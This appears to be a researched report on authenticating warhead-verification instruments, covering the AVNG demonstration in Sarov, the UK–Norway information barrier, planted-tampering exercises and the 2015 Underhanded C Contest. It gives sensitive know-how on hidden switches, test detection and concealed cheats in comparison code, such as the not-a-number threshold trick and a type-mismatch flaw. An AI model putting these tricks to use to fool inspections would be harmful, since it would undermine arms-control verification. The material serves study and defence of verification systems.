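Operators loaded a sealed storage container, about half a metre wide and half a metre high, into a neutron counter with 164 helium-3 tubes arranged in three rings. A germanium detector recorded the gamma rays, which the instrument used to determine whether plutonium was present and to calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The instrument needed this ratio to calculate the total plutonium mass because most of the neutrons used to measure the mass come from plutonium-240. Three pairs of green and red lights then showed whether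 plutonium was present, whether the ratio was below 0.1 and whether the mass was above 2 kilograms.

Besides contributing money, the Americans were to supply the measuring equipment, which Los Alamos had not yet exported when *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) was written. VNIIEF had adapted analysis programs from Livermore and Los Alamos. The Russians installed the system in a shielded room 3.7 metres long.

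The instrument had two computers. The measurement computer ran the detectors, analysed the data and determined whether the item passed. The control computer took commands from the operator's panel, displayed the results and received signals from the door switches and from optical sensors that checked for two grooves cut into the side of the container. Only containers of unclassified test material had these grooves. If the sensors found them, the instrument could run in open mode and display the full data on an external monitor. Otherwise it stayed in secure mode and showed only the lights. An operator could not choose open mode from the panel.

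Data could pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back. The measurement computer therefore received no signal about whether the container had grooves, and it performed the same operations on every item. *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, sets this condition for open mode. Tests in open mode are useful to the inspector only if the instrument measures in exactly the same way in secure mode.

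A 2005 version of the design used a relay to cut the connection between the computers during a measurement. This protects the host's data while the measurement runs, but the relay does not by itself prevent the control computer from sending a message beforehand. One-way data flow protects both the host and the inspector.

The control computer also required operators to calibrate the instrument with known sources and measure the background before they could assay an item. They could repeat a step but not skip one. The background measurement would have exposed plutonium hidden in the next room if it raised the background enough to interfere with the assay. To protect the host's secrets, the instrument kept no measurement data in permanent memory and cleared its temporary memory after each use.

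### Three days in Sarov

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the three-day demonstration day by day. The AVNG and its plutonium sources were in a secure area of VNIIEF, while the Americans sat in a conference room in an open area, connected by telephone. Each morning the Russians ran the measurements and filmed them continuously while the operators explained what they were doing. In the afternoon the Americans watched the film, with Russian experts there to answer questions.

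The Russians made seven assays, using three of the four plutonium sources and an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium.

| Day | Item | Mode | Lights that should be green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Open | Presence, ratio |
| 1 | 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Open | All three |
| 2 | 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Open | Presence |
| 2 | Imitator | Open | None |
| 2 | 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Open | Presence, ratio |
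| 3 | 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Open | Presence |
| 3 | The same item with its groove filled in | Secure | Presence |

All the lights were correct. The Russians never measured the fourth source, which would have been the hardest to classify because its mass was only 6 grams above the threshold.

The last assay was the only one in secure mode. The operators filled in the groove so that the sensors would treat the container as classified, removed the external monitor, closed the doors and set the intrusion alarms. The item was a good choice because it should have failed on both ratio and mass, so it would have revealed a switch that forced green lights, if the switch had been on. But the operators knew this item was a test. Unlike the Americans in 2000, the Russians did not measure a real weapon component.

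The testers spent the rest of the third day on abnormal events. They opened a door in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the instrument shut itself down in a controlled way. These tests mainly benefit the host, because they show that an intruder or an accident would not expose secret data.

### Joint design, documents and modules

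*AVNG authentication features*, by American and Russian specialists, lists seven elements that increased the observers' confidence: cooperative design, documentation, dual-mode design, modular design, tags and seals, random choice of items, and authentication of the video.

MacArthur and Langner's team call the AVNG "partial cooperative design." The two sides had discussed the concept, the purchase of parts and the tests at many joint meetings, but VNIIEF built the finished instrument alone, so the Americans had no trusted copy to compare it with. The American observers recognised every component in the film and knew how the instrument should operate. They could therefore have noticed a missing part, an unexplained extra cabinet or a plan that gave the measurement computer information about the mode, but not an altered chip in a familiar-looking box.

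Documentation could have revealed a flaw in the plans or a suspicious instruction in the program. *AVNG System Software* (Modenov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) lists a requirement that the source code of the programs and the operating system be open to expert analysis. VNIIEF chose eCos, the free operating system that White had favoured. Access to the source code helps only if the instrument runs a program built from it, and the seven elements do not include rebuilding the program and comparing it with the installed one.

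The requirement also did not mention the software inside the commercial devices. The measurement computer regularly checked that each device was still connected, for example by requesting its software version, but the commercial spectrometer, which builds the gamma-ray spectrum, could still have altered the data before any of the open code ran. The reliance on software was partly a Russian preference. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, note that the instrument relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had. This gave an inspector more to examine.

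After an early version with more than a hundred signal lines proved unreliable, VNIIEF switched to off-the-shelf electronic modules, each with a single, well-defined function. *AVNG authentication features* mentions random selection of modules for examination only as a possibility. The modular design made the system easier to understand during the demonstration, but it could not have revealed a tampered module.

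### What the two modes could reveal

The open mode would have revealed a faulty detector, a wrong threshold or a switch that was always on. Because data flowed only one way, the control computer could not simply trigger a switch in the measurement computer. Volkswagen's cheating software depended on detecting the test, and the AVNG was designed to keep the most obvious sign of a test from reaching the measurement computer.

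The computer might still have found other triggers. According to Modenov and colleagues, it exchanged data with the battery unit that kept the system running in a power cut. The Mayak guidelines had recommended a battery unit that could not exchange data, because one that could might pass on a trigger. The measurement computer also sent data to the printer or terminal used for detailed results. Unless that connection was one-way too, the computer might have detected whether a printer was attached. The timing of the signal that told it to start could also have carried a message. An inspector with access to the cabinet could trace these few connections in an afternoon, but the American observers were in another building.

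The sources' own radiation is a harder problem, because weapon pits contain metal and the four plutonium sources held oxide powder. In oxide, alpha particles from the plutonium strike oxygen and release extra neutrons, which a neutron counter like the AVNG's can measure. The American system of 2000 tested for oxide using this effect and a gamma-ray peak from oxygen. A program in the AVNG could have run the same test and falsified the result only when the item was metal. The oxide sources also contained far more plutonium-238 than weapons plutonium does. A hidden switch could have used either difference to recognise a test, and one-way data flow could not have prevented this. To detect such a switch, the observers would have needed to measure a metal source of weapons-grade plutonium, known to be too light to pass, in secure mode.

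### Trust in the Russian reference sources

All the organisations that made, analysed and certified the plutonium sources were Russian. The Institute of Physics and Power Engineering (IPPE), which analysed the isotopes, also ran the acceptance tests.

The Americans received the data from the acceptance tests and confirmed that the results agreed with the certificates. This check would have caught an error in the analysis or a careless forgery, because the gamma-ray, neutron and heat measurements all had to fit the same masses and isotopes. But Russian staff had recorded the data on Russian-run equipment, so the Americans verified the calculations and not the plutonium itself.

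If every source had contained 20% less plutonium than its certificate stated, and VNIIEF had calibrated the AVNG to the false values, all the masses on the external monitor would have agreed with the certificates. But the instrument would have passed any item with more than 1.6 kilograms of plutonium instead of 2. The fraud would also have required false acceptance data, and so the cooperation of several Russian laboratories, which a government could have arranged but an insider at one laboratory could not.

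Tags and seals covered the next stage. The IPPE put each source into a storage container, which was then sealed. Operators at VNIIEF checked the seals' identity and condition on camera during the demonstration. This check can reveal that someone exchanged or opened a container on the way to Sarov, but not that the contents were wrong when it was sealed. The seals protected the sources but not the instrument, although the 2001 requirements had called for tamper-indicating features on every cabinet that protected the equipment.

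The Americans could have reduced their dependence on the Russian sources with fairly little effort. They could have measured a small californium source at home, which would have been much easier to ship than kilograms of plutonium, and used it in open mode to check whether the neutron counter was counting correctly. In 2001 Langner and colleagues had described an electronic pulse simulator that would imitate a detector's signals, so that an inspector could test the electronics without a source controlled by the host. Neither method appears among the seven elements.

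### The operators, the observers' choices and the video

The American observers made several requests during the demonstration. At one point they chose which plutonium source the Russians would measure next, a request that would have exposed a display that followed a fixed script. At another they asked for a calibration with the empty background container instead of the one that held radioactive sources. The instrument correctly reported that the calibration had failed. This request would have exposed a system that always reported success.

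The observers made these choices by telephone, and the Russian operators then fetched the container, loaded it and started the measurement. The operators therefore knew each choice while they could still signal to the instrument, and could easily have set a hidden switch to suit it. A random choice is much more useful if it is made after the operator's last contact with the controls, as in Pitts's challenge measurements.

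The observers also had to establish that the video showed that morning's work. Each day they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera" at particular moments and checked that the operators responded at the right time. The video included the telephone calls, and the observers compared it with their own timed notes. For open-mode measurements, they also compared printouts with the display in the video.

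These steps would have exposed a film made before that day and made it difficult to splice in an old recording close to a telephone request. Between requests, the film's authenticity depended on trusting the operators. The Russians had a few hours to alter it before the Americans watched it, and the copies went to the United States only after a review. Editing a long continuous film convincingly in one morning would have been very hard in 2009 but is much easier now, so repeating the procedure would require more frequent requests or live video.

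A genuine film would show the correct container entering the counter and the correct light coming on, whether a real measurement or a hidden switch had triggered the light. The check on the video replaced the observers' presence in the room, and an inspector in the room would still have had to do all of the authentication.

*AVNG authentication features* concludes that authentication will not generally produce absolute confidence but will consist of many layers of measures. This approach is sound if a cheat has to defeat each layer separately. In Sarov, Russia was the potential cheat, and it built the instrument, certified the sources, employed the operators and held the camera, so a single government decision could have compromised most of the layers at once. The main exceptions were the American codes and measuring equipment, and VNIIEF had sole custody of both once they arrived. None of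 this suggests that the Russians cheated, since they were completing a contract and had no real warheads to hide from the instrument.

### What the designers concluded

In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) of Livermore assumed that the host would supply the equipment even after joint development, because the host's own safety and security rules apply inside its facilities. He called joint measurements on plutonium standards "not the ideal solution" for authentication, though they gave the inspecting side some confidence.

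Luke was more positive about cooperative design, concluding that it is possible between adversaries but takes a great deal of work. The AVNG's narrow task helped, since both sides had agreed on the three attributes and assumed that they needed an information barrier. Luke thought the Americans would have been shut out of the discussion if the Russians had first had to analyse which information was at risk. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but he still thought they should have communicated more.

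The project also took too long. More than seven years passed between the contract and the demonstration, and staff turnover, budgets and policymakers all caused delays. Turnover should also worry an inspector because much of the Americans' confidence came from having followed the design for years, and that knowledge is lost when the people who have it leave.

MacArthur and Langner's Los Alamos team, which included Russian co-authors, agreed that joint design increases confidence but does not "solve" authentication. The two sides still have to settle who has last access to the instrument. Adding a third country would make joint development harder, because its experts would have to be convinced too. Luke wanted each country to do more work on its own before starting another joint design, except under agreements with conditions similar to the AVNG's.

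### After the demonstration

The two laboratories presented the finished project at a conference in July 2010. Smith and MacArthur describe the AVNG in the past tense and mention no use of it in an inspection. The latest papers they list are from that conference. The Trilateral Initiative also produced a Model Verification Agreement, which contains draft legal terms for this kind of monitoring. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood argue that it could still be the basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states.

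The Mayak store, for which the AVNG was a prototype, holds about 25 tons of plutonium in pits, according to NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024). Russia had promised not to use this plutonium in weapons. It is part of a 40-ton stock, most of which Russia had assigned for disposal under an agreement with the United States. Russia had formally withdrawn from that agreement by November 2025, according to The Moscow Times's *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money* (2025).

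## The UK–Norway information barrier

Russia and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so they could in principle have agreed to share some weapon secrets while they developed the AVNG. The United Kingdom and Norway could not do so when they began designing an information barrier together in 2007, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United Kingdom from helping it acquire any.

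### Why the two states worked together

The project also grew out of that treaty, whose Article VI commits all its members to work towards nuclear disarmament. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) traces the project to 1998, when the British government announced a study of how to verify reductions in nuclear weapons. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, Britain offered to continue this research with a state without nuclear weapons. The conference failed partly because many states doubted that the nuclear powers still intended to disarm. Cliff and his co-authors belong to VERTIC, a London research organisation that observed the project independently.

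The Norwegian researchers wanted to find out how a state without nuclear weapons could increase confidence in another state's disarmament. Such a state depends heavily on its instruments. It has no warheads to test them on, and the host does not have to worry about a reciprocal inspection.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe how they stayed within the treaty. They held their first exercises in Norway, using a cobalt-60 source instead of plutonium, and based the imaginary weapons laboratory on features that any such laboratory might have. Under the same limits, Norwegian engineers working on the instrument could use published data on plutonium's gamma rays but could not learn the composition, mass or shape of a British warhead, so the thresholds and test samples had to come from unclassified sources. In Reistad's *Disarmament Verification*, a Norwegian participant calls the treaty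 the "stimulus and boundary" of the work.

### What the exercises required of the equipment

In the first exercises, Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that wanted to dismantle its last ten bombs. Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state that sent inspectors to verify the dismantlement of one of the bombs. The inspectors made a preparatory visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through several days of dismantlement.

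Torland's staff did not let the inspectors watch them take the bomb out of its transport container, as Mykkeltveit (2012) notes in *Semiannual Technical Summary*. After each stage, the inspectors received a sealed container and needed to know whether it still held the declared item. The instrument therefore had to be portable and quick enough to use repeatedly.

Torland supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements under the inspectors' supervision. The inspectors could use their own computers only in a separate low-security room. Norway and the United Kingdom expected a real host to let written notes and photographs of seals pass between the two areas, but probably not computers or complex data files. Inspectors therefore could not count on connecting a laptop to the instrument beside the warhead. They would have to examine the instrument beforehand,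 or parts of it that the host allowed out.

In December 2010 the two states swapped roles at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which added realistic security and safety rules. The Norwegian inspectors had to plan how to use a radiation detector with an information barrier in a storage building. The hosts would not describe how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge how well the detector would work or how someone might fool it. They also knew too little about the building to rule out other ways of falsifying the measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection plan. Even a sound instrument is of limited use if inspectors don't know what is between it and the declared item, or what is in the next room.

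### How the instrument reached a result

The 2009 instrument consisted of a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from standard commercial components. AWE built one prototype, and two Norwegian institutes built another to the same design. The unit recorded the gamma-ray energies, compared them with those of the declared material, and showed a green light if the material was present or a red light if there was none or too little. It then deleted the data.

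These prototypes looked for cobalt-60, which is easy to recognise because it emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies. Plutonium was harder to check. The team's later instrument had to confirm that plutonium-239 was present and then determine whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. Kütt and Glaser describe the instrument as a set of custom-made modules, with an 8-bit microcontroller (a small chip that combines a processor and memory) to process the data.

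A common way to find the ratio, which Karpius and Williams also chose for their minimum-function design, compares the plutonium-240 peak at 642 keV with the plutonium-239 peak at 646 keV. The ratio of the numbers of atoms is

N₂₄₀/N₂₃₉ = (A₆₄₂/A₆₄₆) × (T₂₄₀/T₂₃₉) × (b₆₄₆/b₆₄₂)

where A is the area of each peak, T is the half-life of each isotope, and b is the fraction of decays that produce the gamma ray. Plutonium-240 has a half-life of about 6,560 years and plutonium-239 about 24,100 years. If there is one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, the 642 keV peak will be about 30% as large as the other. A container wall absorbs nearly the same share of both gamma rays, so the software can calculate the ratio without knowing the item's mass.

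According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team first tested the instrument in autumn 2012 at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, on a range of plutonium samples of hundreds of grams each. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. The team then modified the instrument to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 tested the new analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

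The team used the results to assess how often the light would be wrong under laboratory conditions, but the 2015 account gives no error rates. These rates would be important for interpreting results on items whose composition the inspector doesn't know. If genuine warheads produced a false red light 5% of the time, an honest host that presented 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one false red light.

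The instrument also lacked a mass test. A gamma-ray detector picks up radiation mainly from the surface of a thick piece of plutonium, so an inspector also needs neutron measurements to determine its mass reliably. A host might therefore be able to pass a decoy containing a few hundred grams of weapons-grade plutonium without any hidden switch. In 2010 the partners identified a mass threshold as a necessary next step, but pointed out that the instrument cannot test for mass if the host has not declared a mass.

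### The authentication plan

In June 2007, the year the project began, Tolk of Sandia told a Norwegian disarmament study group that the American approach combined random selection, destructive examination, seals and software comparison. He also advised buying all the processors and memory chips from one production lot where practical. Chips from one lot should be nearly identical, so examining a few gives an inspector a better basis for judging the rest.

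The UK–Norway design made some of these checks easier. Both states knew the design, and its electronics were meant to make unauthorised changes easy to see. Before a measurement, the host could replace any module at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors could examine the removed module. After the measurement, they might also examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

The data processing module is probably the most useful place for a hidden switch, because it determines which light comes on. When a module is exchanged before the measurement, a host that brings the replacement from its own store could keep clean modules in the instrument, hand one over on request, and install an altered one in its place. The inspectors should therefore choose the replacement at random from a stock that both sides have already sealed.

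The partners tried only part of this programme.

| Measure | What they did | What they did not do in the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Built a prototype in each country to one agreed design | Adapt the instrument to a real warhead facility |
| Several copies | Used both prototypes in 2009 | Draw from a stock of identical units |
| Random choice and destructive examination | Designed replaceable modules | Select modules and take them apart |
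| Seals | Marked and checked seals on containers and rooms | Guard the instrument itself with seals |
| Software comparison | Wrote two versions of the plutonium software and later published the code | Compare the installed program with a trusted copy |

The exercise teams assumed that both sides had authenticated and certified the equipment. During the 2009 visit, the inspectors used the information barrier four times and checked all the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors. The barrier confirmed the declared material each time, but an instrument that always showed green would have given the same four results. The team had tested both prototypes beforehand, but those tests would not have revealed a hidden switch that the host left off until the visit.

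To learn which would be easier to authenticate, the team wrote the plutonium instrument's analysis program in both Ada, a high-level language, and assembly code, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions. Ada is easier to read, but the inspector also has to trust the compiler. Assembly code takes longer to understand but leaves much less room for a tool to add instructions unnoticed. A tester could also run both programs on the same recorded spectra and investigate any disagreement, but this would not catch mistakes in the agreed analysis, because both programs would share them.

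### Weaknesses the partners found

The inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to seals that the host had supplied, and photographed the random pattern. They later photographed the seals again and switched rapidly between the old and new images on their own computers to spot any change. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal satisfactorily. The partners thought the seals might be adequate for short periods but wanted new ideas for longer ones. An instrument stored between annual inspections would need protection for much longer than the few days of the exercise.

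The host also had too few staff. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered them, and some inspectors had a chance to take measurements unsupervised. A real host would regard this as a threat to its certification and might restrict access to the instrument further.

Several moments during the exercise gave the host a chance to divert material or falsify a measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom asked whether a host would take such a risk, since it could not have predicted these chances and they were unlikely to recur. This gives some reassurance about improvised cheating, but not about a hidden switch, which the host can prepare months in advance and use at every inspection.

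Both teams reported high confidence in the result despite obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures. They also became friendlier over the week. The partners later distinguished between trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, and confidence, which rests on evidence. They warned that familiarity could lead inspectors to confuse the two. Joint design carries the same risk, because engineers who have worked together for years may be reluctant to suspect their colleagues' state of cheating.

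None of the measurements could establish that Torland's bomb was the weapon it had declared, which the partners called the initialisation problem. The barrier could show only that the item had the agreed attribute, and the documents about the bomb's history came from Torland. Even a perfectly authenticated instrument would not have solved this problem.

The instrument became more complex as the partners added functions. In 2010 they expected this to continue and said the project needed outside review. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, also called for peer review when the plutonium version was nearly complete. By 2015 the partners described the instrument as a research tool, not a system ready for inspections. They had also concluded that nobody could decide what authentication had to protect against without knowing the inspection procedure.

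### What joint design settles

Joint design gave Norway a working unit of its own, which the American observers of the AVNG had lacked. The Norwegian engineers knew what each module was for, had agreed on the calculation, and could test their prototype without British staff present. If Britain had proposed an unnecessary input or a suspicious program instruction, the Norwegians could have objected before anyone built it.

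A shared design does not guarantee that a particular unit matches it. In a real inspection, the host could build a unit to the agreed drawings but fit a microcontroller with a different program. The host could also build a unit that matches the design, then alter it during certification or months of storage. Norway's copy would be unaffected, but it would help only if inspectors could compare it with the unit in the host's building.

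The inspector therefore still has to check manufacture by examining chips and reading the installed program, and to protect the stored unit with seals and cameras. Joint design makes these checks more useful because the inspector knows what a genuine unit should contain.

### Later work on the instrument

The partners published the software and circuit drawings so other researchers could look for weaknesses. Some of the first published criticism came from Norway, in *Investigating the method of UK* by Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019). They re-examined gamma-ray data from the plutonium samples and found discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks. They also thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they studied how other radioactive sources could falsify the result.

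Peak fitting is critical when the plutonium-240 peak is small and close to others. If the limit for the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.10, an item with a true ratio of 0.12 should fail, but it would pass if the software underestimated the plutonium-240 peak by more than a sixth. Americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages, emits a gamma ray only about 1 keV below the plutonium-240 peak, so a poor fit could count some of its signal as plutonium-240 and make a genuine old warhead fail. A host could exploit such errors with a carefully chosen source, without altering the instrument.

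In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021), Norwegian researchers tried the method on used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive materials. The ratios generally agreed well with those from FRAM, the established laboratory program, with some discrepancies caused partly by the other radioactive materials. These preliminary results support the calculation but provide no evidence about hidden switches, since the researchers tested the analysis method, not the finished instrument.

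Norway and the United Kingdom later joined Sweden and the United States in a four-country verification partnership. Vavrek and colleagues note that its LETTERPRESS exercise dealt more with verifying warheads than with authenticating equipment. In June 2022 the partnership completed a demonstration at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, that focused on authentication. It used equipment inside a sensitive facility to study how the host's certification affects the inspector's ability to authenticate the data. The 2009 exercise had assumed that both sides had already completed certification and authentication.

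## Exercises in which tampering was planted for others to find

The 2009 British–Norwegian exercise could not show whether the inspectors would have noticed a hidden switch, because nobody had planted one. In a planted-tampering exercise, one team alters some devices and another examines them without knowing whether any were altered, which ones, or how. An umpire with a list of the changes then scores the findings.

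*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, by Johnston and Warner, uses "security theater" to mean measures that look secure but do little to counter a real adversary. Johnston and Warner, who assessed security weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, report finding it often, including in nuclear safeguards. An inspector can follow an authentication procedure carefully without knowing whether it is security theater. Planted tampering can reveal this, because the inspector may fail to find it.

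### What makes a result count

If a team alters 10 of 20 circuit boards, examiners who report all 20 as altered will find every change but also raise ten false alarms, each of which would wrongly accuse the host in a real inspection. The exercise therefore needs unaltered boards, and its published result has to include the false alarms. The team should also open and reclose the housings of the unaltered boards, because otherwise the examiners may only be detecting which screws someone has turned.

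An exercise should allow the same time and access as a real inspection. According to AFCEA, an American association for military electronics and communications, Sandia's red team analyses generally take eight to 12 weeks. New START gave inspectors up to four hours to confirm that their detectors worked. A ten-week exercise can show what specialists might find in a copy they took home, but not what inspectors would find in the unit in the vault. The team that plants the tampering should also control its trigger, since a real host would leave it off while anyone was examining the instrument.

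The people who plant the tampering should not be the ones who designed the checks, because designers tend to plant changes they already know how to detect. Vavrek and colleagues wrote both the simulated attacks on their sodium iodide detector and the test that exposed them. That was reasonable for a first demonstration, but it provides little evidence about attacks they did not think of. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a Sandia course for government managers, gives several reasons for not letting developers test their own work, including "You Find What You Look For" and "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly".

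### What ten out of ten proves

Even a perfect score in a small exercise leaves a lot of doubt. If examiners miss a share m of all alterations, and the alterations are independent of each other, the chance that they find all ten of ten is (1 − m)¹⁰. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that would produce such a score only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)¹⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

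At 95% confidence, the examiners could therefore still be missing about one alteration in four. The same method gives limits for other results.

| Planted changes found | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 39% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 30 of 30 | 10% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Examiners who clear all ten untouched boards in an exercise might still wrongly flag up to 26% of untouched boards in general.

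These limits optimistically assume that the planted changes are a random sample of the changes a host would make. A host would look for the alteration that examiners are worst at finding and use it every time. Ten versions of one trick also test little more than one version would, since examiners who can find one can probably find them all.

### The national laboratories' record

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory prepared four demonstrations of authentication for a Trilateral Initiative workshop in 2002, which Kouzes and colleagues describe.

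1. To confirm software on site, the inspector compares the installed program with a trusted copy.
2. To examine software at home, reviewers draw one flow diagram from the written requirements and another from the source code, investigate every difference, and then test the program at its limits.
3. To examine hardware, specialists feed a chip many combinations of inputs and check the outputs against its documentation.
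4. To detect changes in a seal or an enclosure, a program aligns two photographs so that an examiner can switch rapidly between them. The alignment makes this possible even with a hand-held camera.

These were demonstrations of technique, and Kouzes and colleagues report no altered devices and no detection rate. They asked eight manufacturers for detailed documentation, and their representatives said it was unavailable. When pressed, two companies were willing to start on a confidentiality agreement, but only one agreement was in place after four months. An exercise that gave its examiners complete drawings of every commercial part would therefore overstate what a real inspector could do.

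The laboratories have also published vulnerability assessments, but some of these look for leaks of secret information rather than tampering. Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson (2001), in *A vulnerability assessment of a general attribute measurement system*, say that the purpose is to assure a host that an instrument cannot reveal the host's secrets to an inspector. An instrument with a hidden switch that forces a green light could pass such an assessment, because the switch leaks nothing.

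Other papers mention testing without giving a result that bears on tampering. White reports that TRADS, an attribute system from Sandia, went through a rigorous measurement campaign in a realistic laboratory setting, which is evidence that it measured correctly. *Third Generation Attribute Measuring System*, on a later American design, lists "vulnerability reviews" among possible authentication steps.

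Sandia's search for drilled and repaired holes in the TRIS case, which did not involve the electronics, is the closest thing to planted tampering in the laboratories' published work on template instruments.

Robbins and colleagues set out a method that could support a proper exercise. They define red teaming as authorised assessment for defensive purposes that considers a particular adversary's goals, knowledge, skills and tools. Of the eight types they describe, hypothesis testing comes closest to a planted-tampering exercise. It often involves several teams of attackers, a blue team of defenders and a white team that usually acts as umpire. They advise managers to state a hypothesis that the results could reject, plan the measurements in advance, avoid rules that restrict the attackers too much, and check for conflicts of interest.

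They also advise against red teaming when the sponsor is "not prepared for an extreme answer". In arms control, that answer might be that specialists cannot authenticate an instrument that two governments have already agreed on.

Most red teams, however, attack a system and report which attacks worked, without measuring how often inspectors would notice the tampering. The Los Alamos specialists, for example, defeated every seal they tried. To measure detection, they would have had to mix the defeated seals with intact ones and give them all to an inspector.

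The assurance levels that Pacific Northwest's specialists developed have a similar gap. In *Authentication Assurance Levels*, Kouzes, Cash and colleagues (2002) wanted to quantify the assurance that a given set of procedures provides, and said that this assurance must cover sophisticated, deliberate subversion. The levels grade the checks that inspectors carry out. Without tests that use planted changes, nobody can say how many changes an inspector would miss at level 3, or whether level 4 is much better.

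No national laboratory appears to have published an exercise in which one team put a hidden switch in a warhead-measuring instrument and a separate team searched for it blind, with untouched units as controls. NTI's *Warhead Confirmation & Radiation Measurements* lists about 50 technical papers, most of them from American laboratories, and no title refers to such an exercise. Titles are weak evidence, and the laboratories may have run classified exercises. They would have a good reason for secrecy, since a host could use a published list of missed alterations to decide what to try. But they could publish the numbers of units, detections and false alarms without describing the alterations.

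### The 2015 Underhanded C Contest

In 2015 NTI sponsored a public competition outside the laboratories, the Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to hide a cheat in the function that compares an inspected warhead's spectrum with a template.

The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gave entrants three months to write a function that would normally reject false warheads, but would accept one with missing fissile material under conditions that the host could arrange. They earned more points for short, readable code, for a trigger that would rarely occur by accident, and for a flaw that would pass as an honest mistake if found. The organisers asked entrants to explain the flaw in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing the trick.

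The contest received more than 40 entries, about a third of which used the same trick, according to its organiser, Scott Craver (Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*). When a calculation has no defined answer, such as zero divided by zero, the computer stores a value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is below a threshold is false. A program that rejects an object only when its similarity score is below the threshold will therefore accept an object whose score is "not a number".

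That value is hard to produce with a real object. Philipp Klenze's entry used a standard formula for comparing counts that broke down when one energy channel reached about 1,686 counts. He suggested hiding an X-ray source or a short-lived isotope with one strong peak in the decoy and aiming for 1,860 counts. Chance variation at that level is about 43 counts, so the target is four standard deviations above the trigger point and the trick would almost never fail.

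Other entries relied on conditions on the computer itself. One gave a false match if the clock ran backwards during the measurement, which made all the counts negative. Another was triggered by a change in the user number that owned a log file, and two by a change in the number of available processors. Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not completely rule out such tampering, because the host has physical custody of the machine. The rules for simple equipment would help, since an instrument with no operating system has no file owners to change.

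Linus Åkesson won with a program of about 60 lines. One part stored each count as an eight-byte number, but another part, in a separate file, read the same memory as four-byte numbers because "float_t" meant different things in the two files. As a result, the second part read only the first half of the spectrum. It also compressed the counts, reading 10 as about 2.6 and 1,000 as about 4.5. A host could remove most of the fissile material and add another source that emits strongly at higher energies. The program would check that the total count was high enough, ignore the upper half of the spectrum, and treat the rest as similar to the reference.

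Every line of the program does something sensible, so Pacific Northwest's comparison of flow diagrams would probably find nothing wrong. But the flaw is always active, unlike a switch that waits for a signal, so a tester could expose it by feeding the program two spectra that differ only in the upper half. The program would report them as a match. An automatic check of the whole program, like the one Livermore built into ROSE, could compare how the two files describe the shared function. Writing the program in C++ would also have helped, because C++ compilers normally attach the types of a function's inputs to its name, and the two parts would have failed to join. White's comparison of the two languages favoured C for its simplicity, but this flaw is an argument for C++.

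The contest tested concealment well, since the planters were numerous, independent and motivated, but it was a weak test of detection. Every entry had to cheat, so a judge who called every program dishonest would have been right each time. Craver explains why the judges preferred some entries but does not say how many flaws reviewers missed before they read the explanations. A second round could mix honest programs with dishonest ones and give reviewers a fixed number of hours.

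Kütt and colleagues hoped the IBX, their low-cost template instrument, would support similar contests covering both hardware and software. At $700 a unit, 59 altered instruments and 59 untouched ones would cost about $83,000 in parts, and the examiners' time would cost much more.

### A blind test of altered chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos, Becker and colleagues, came closer to measuring detection. It used four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. Because the chips already existed, the red team changed the design files to create small differences between each chip and its plans. The blue team opened the chips, photographed the layer of standard cells with an electron microscope, and searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. CASA, a research cluster at Ruhr University Bochum, summarises the test in its announcement *Detecting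 manipulations in microchips*.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It found every change on the three older chips and missed three subtle ones on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Becker thought that a clean room and a microscope designed for chip imaging would improve the results, and that machine learning might find the changes the team had missed.

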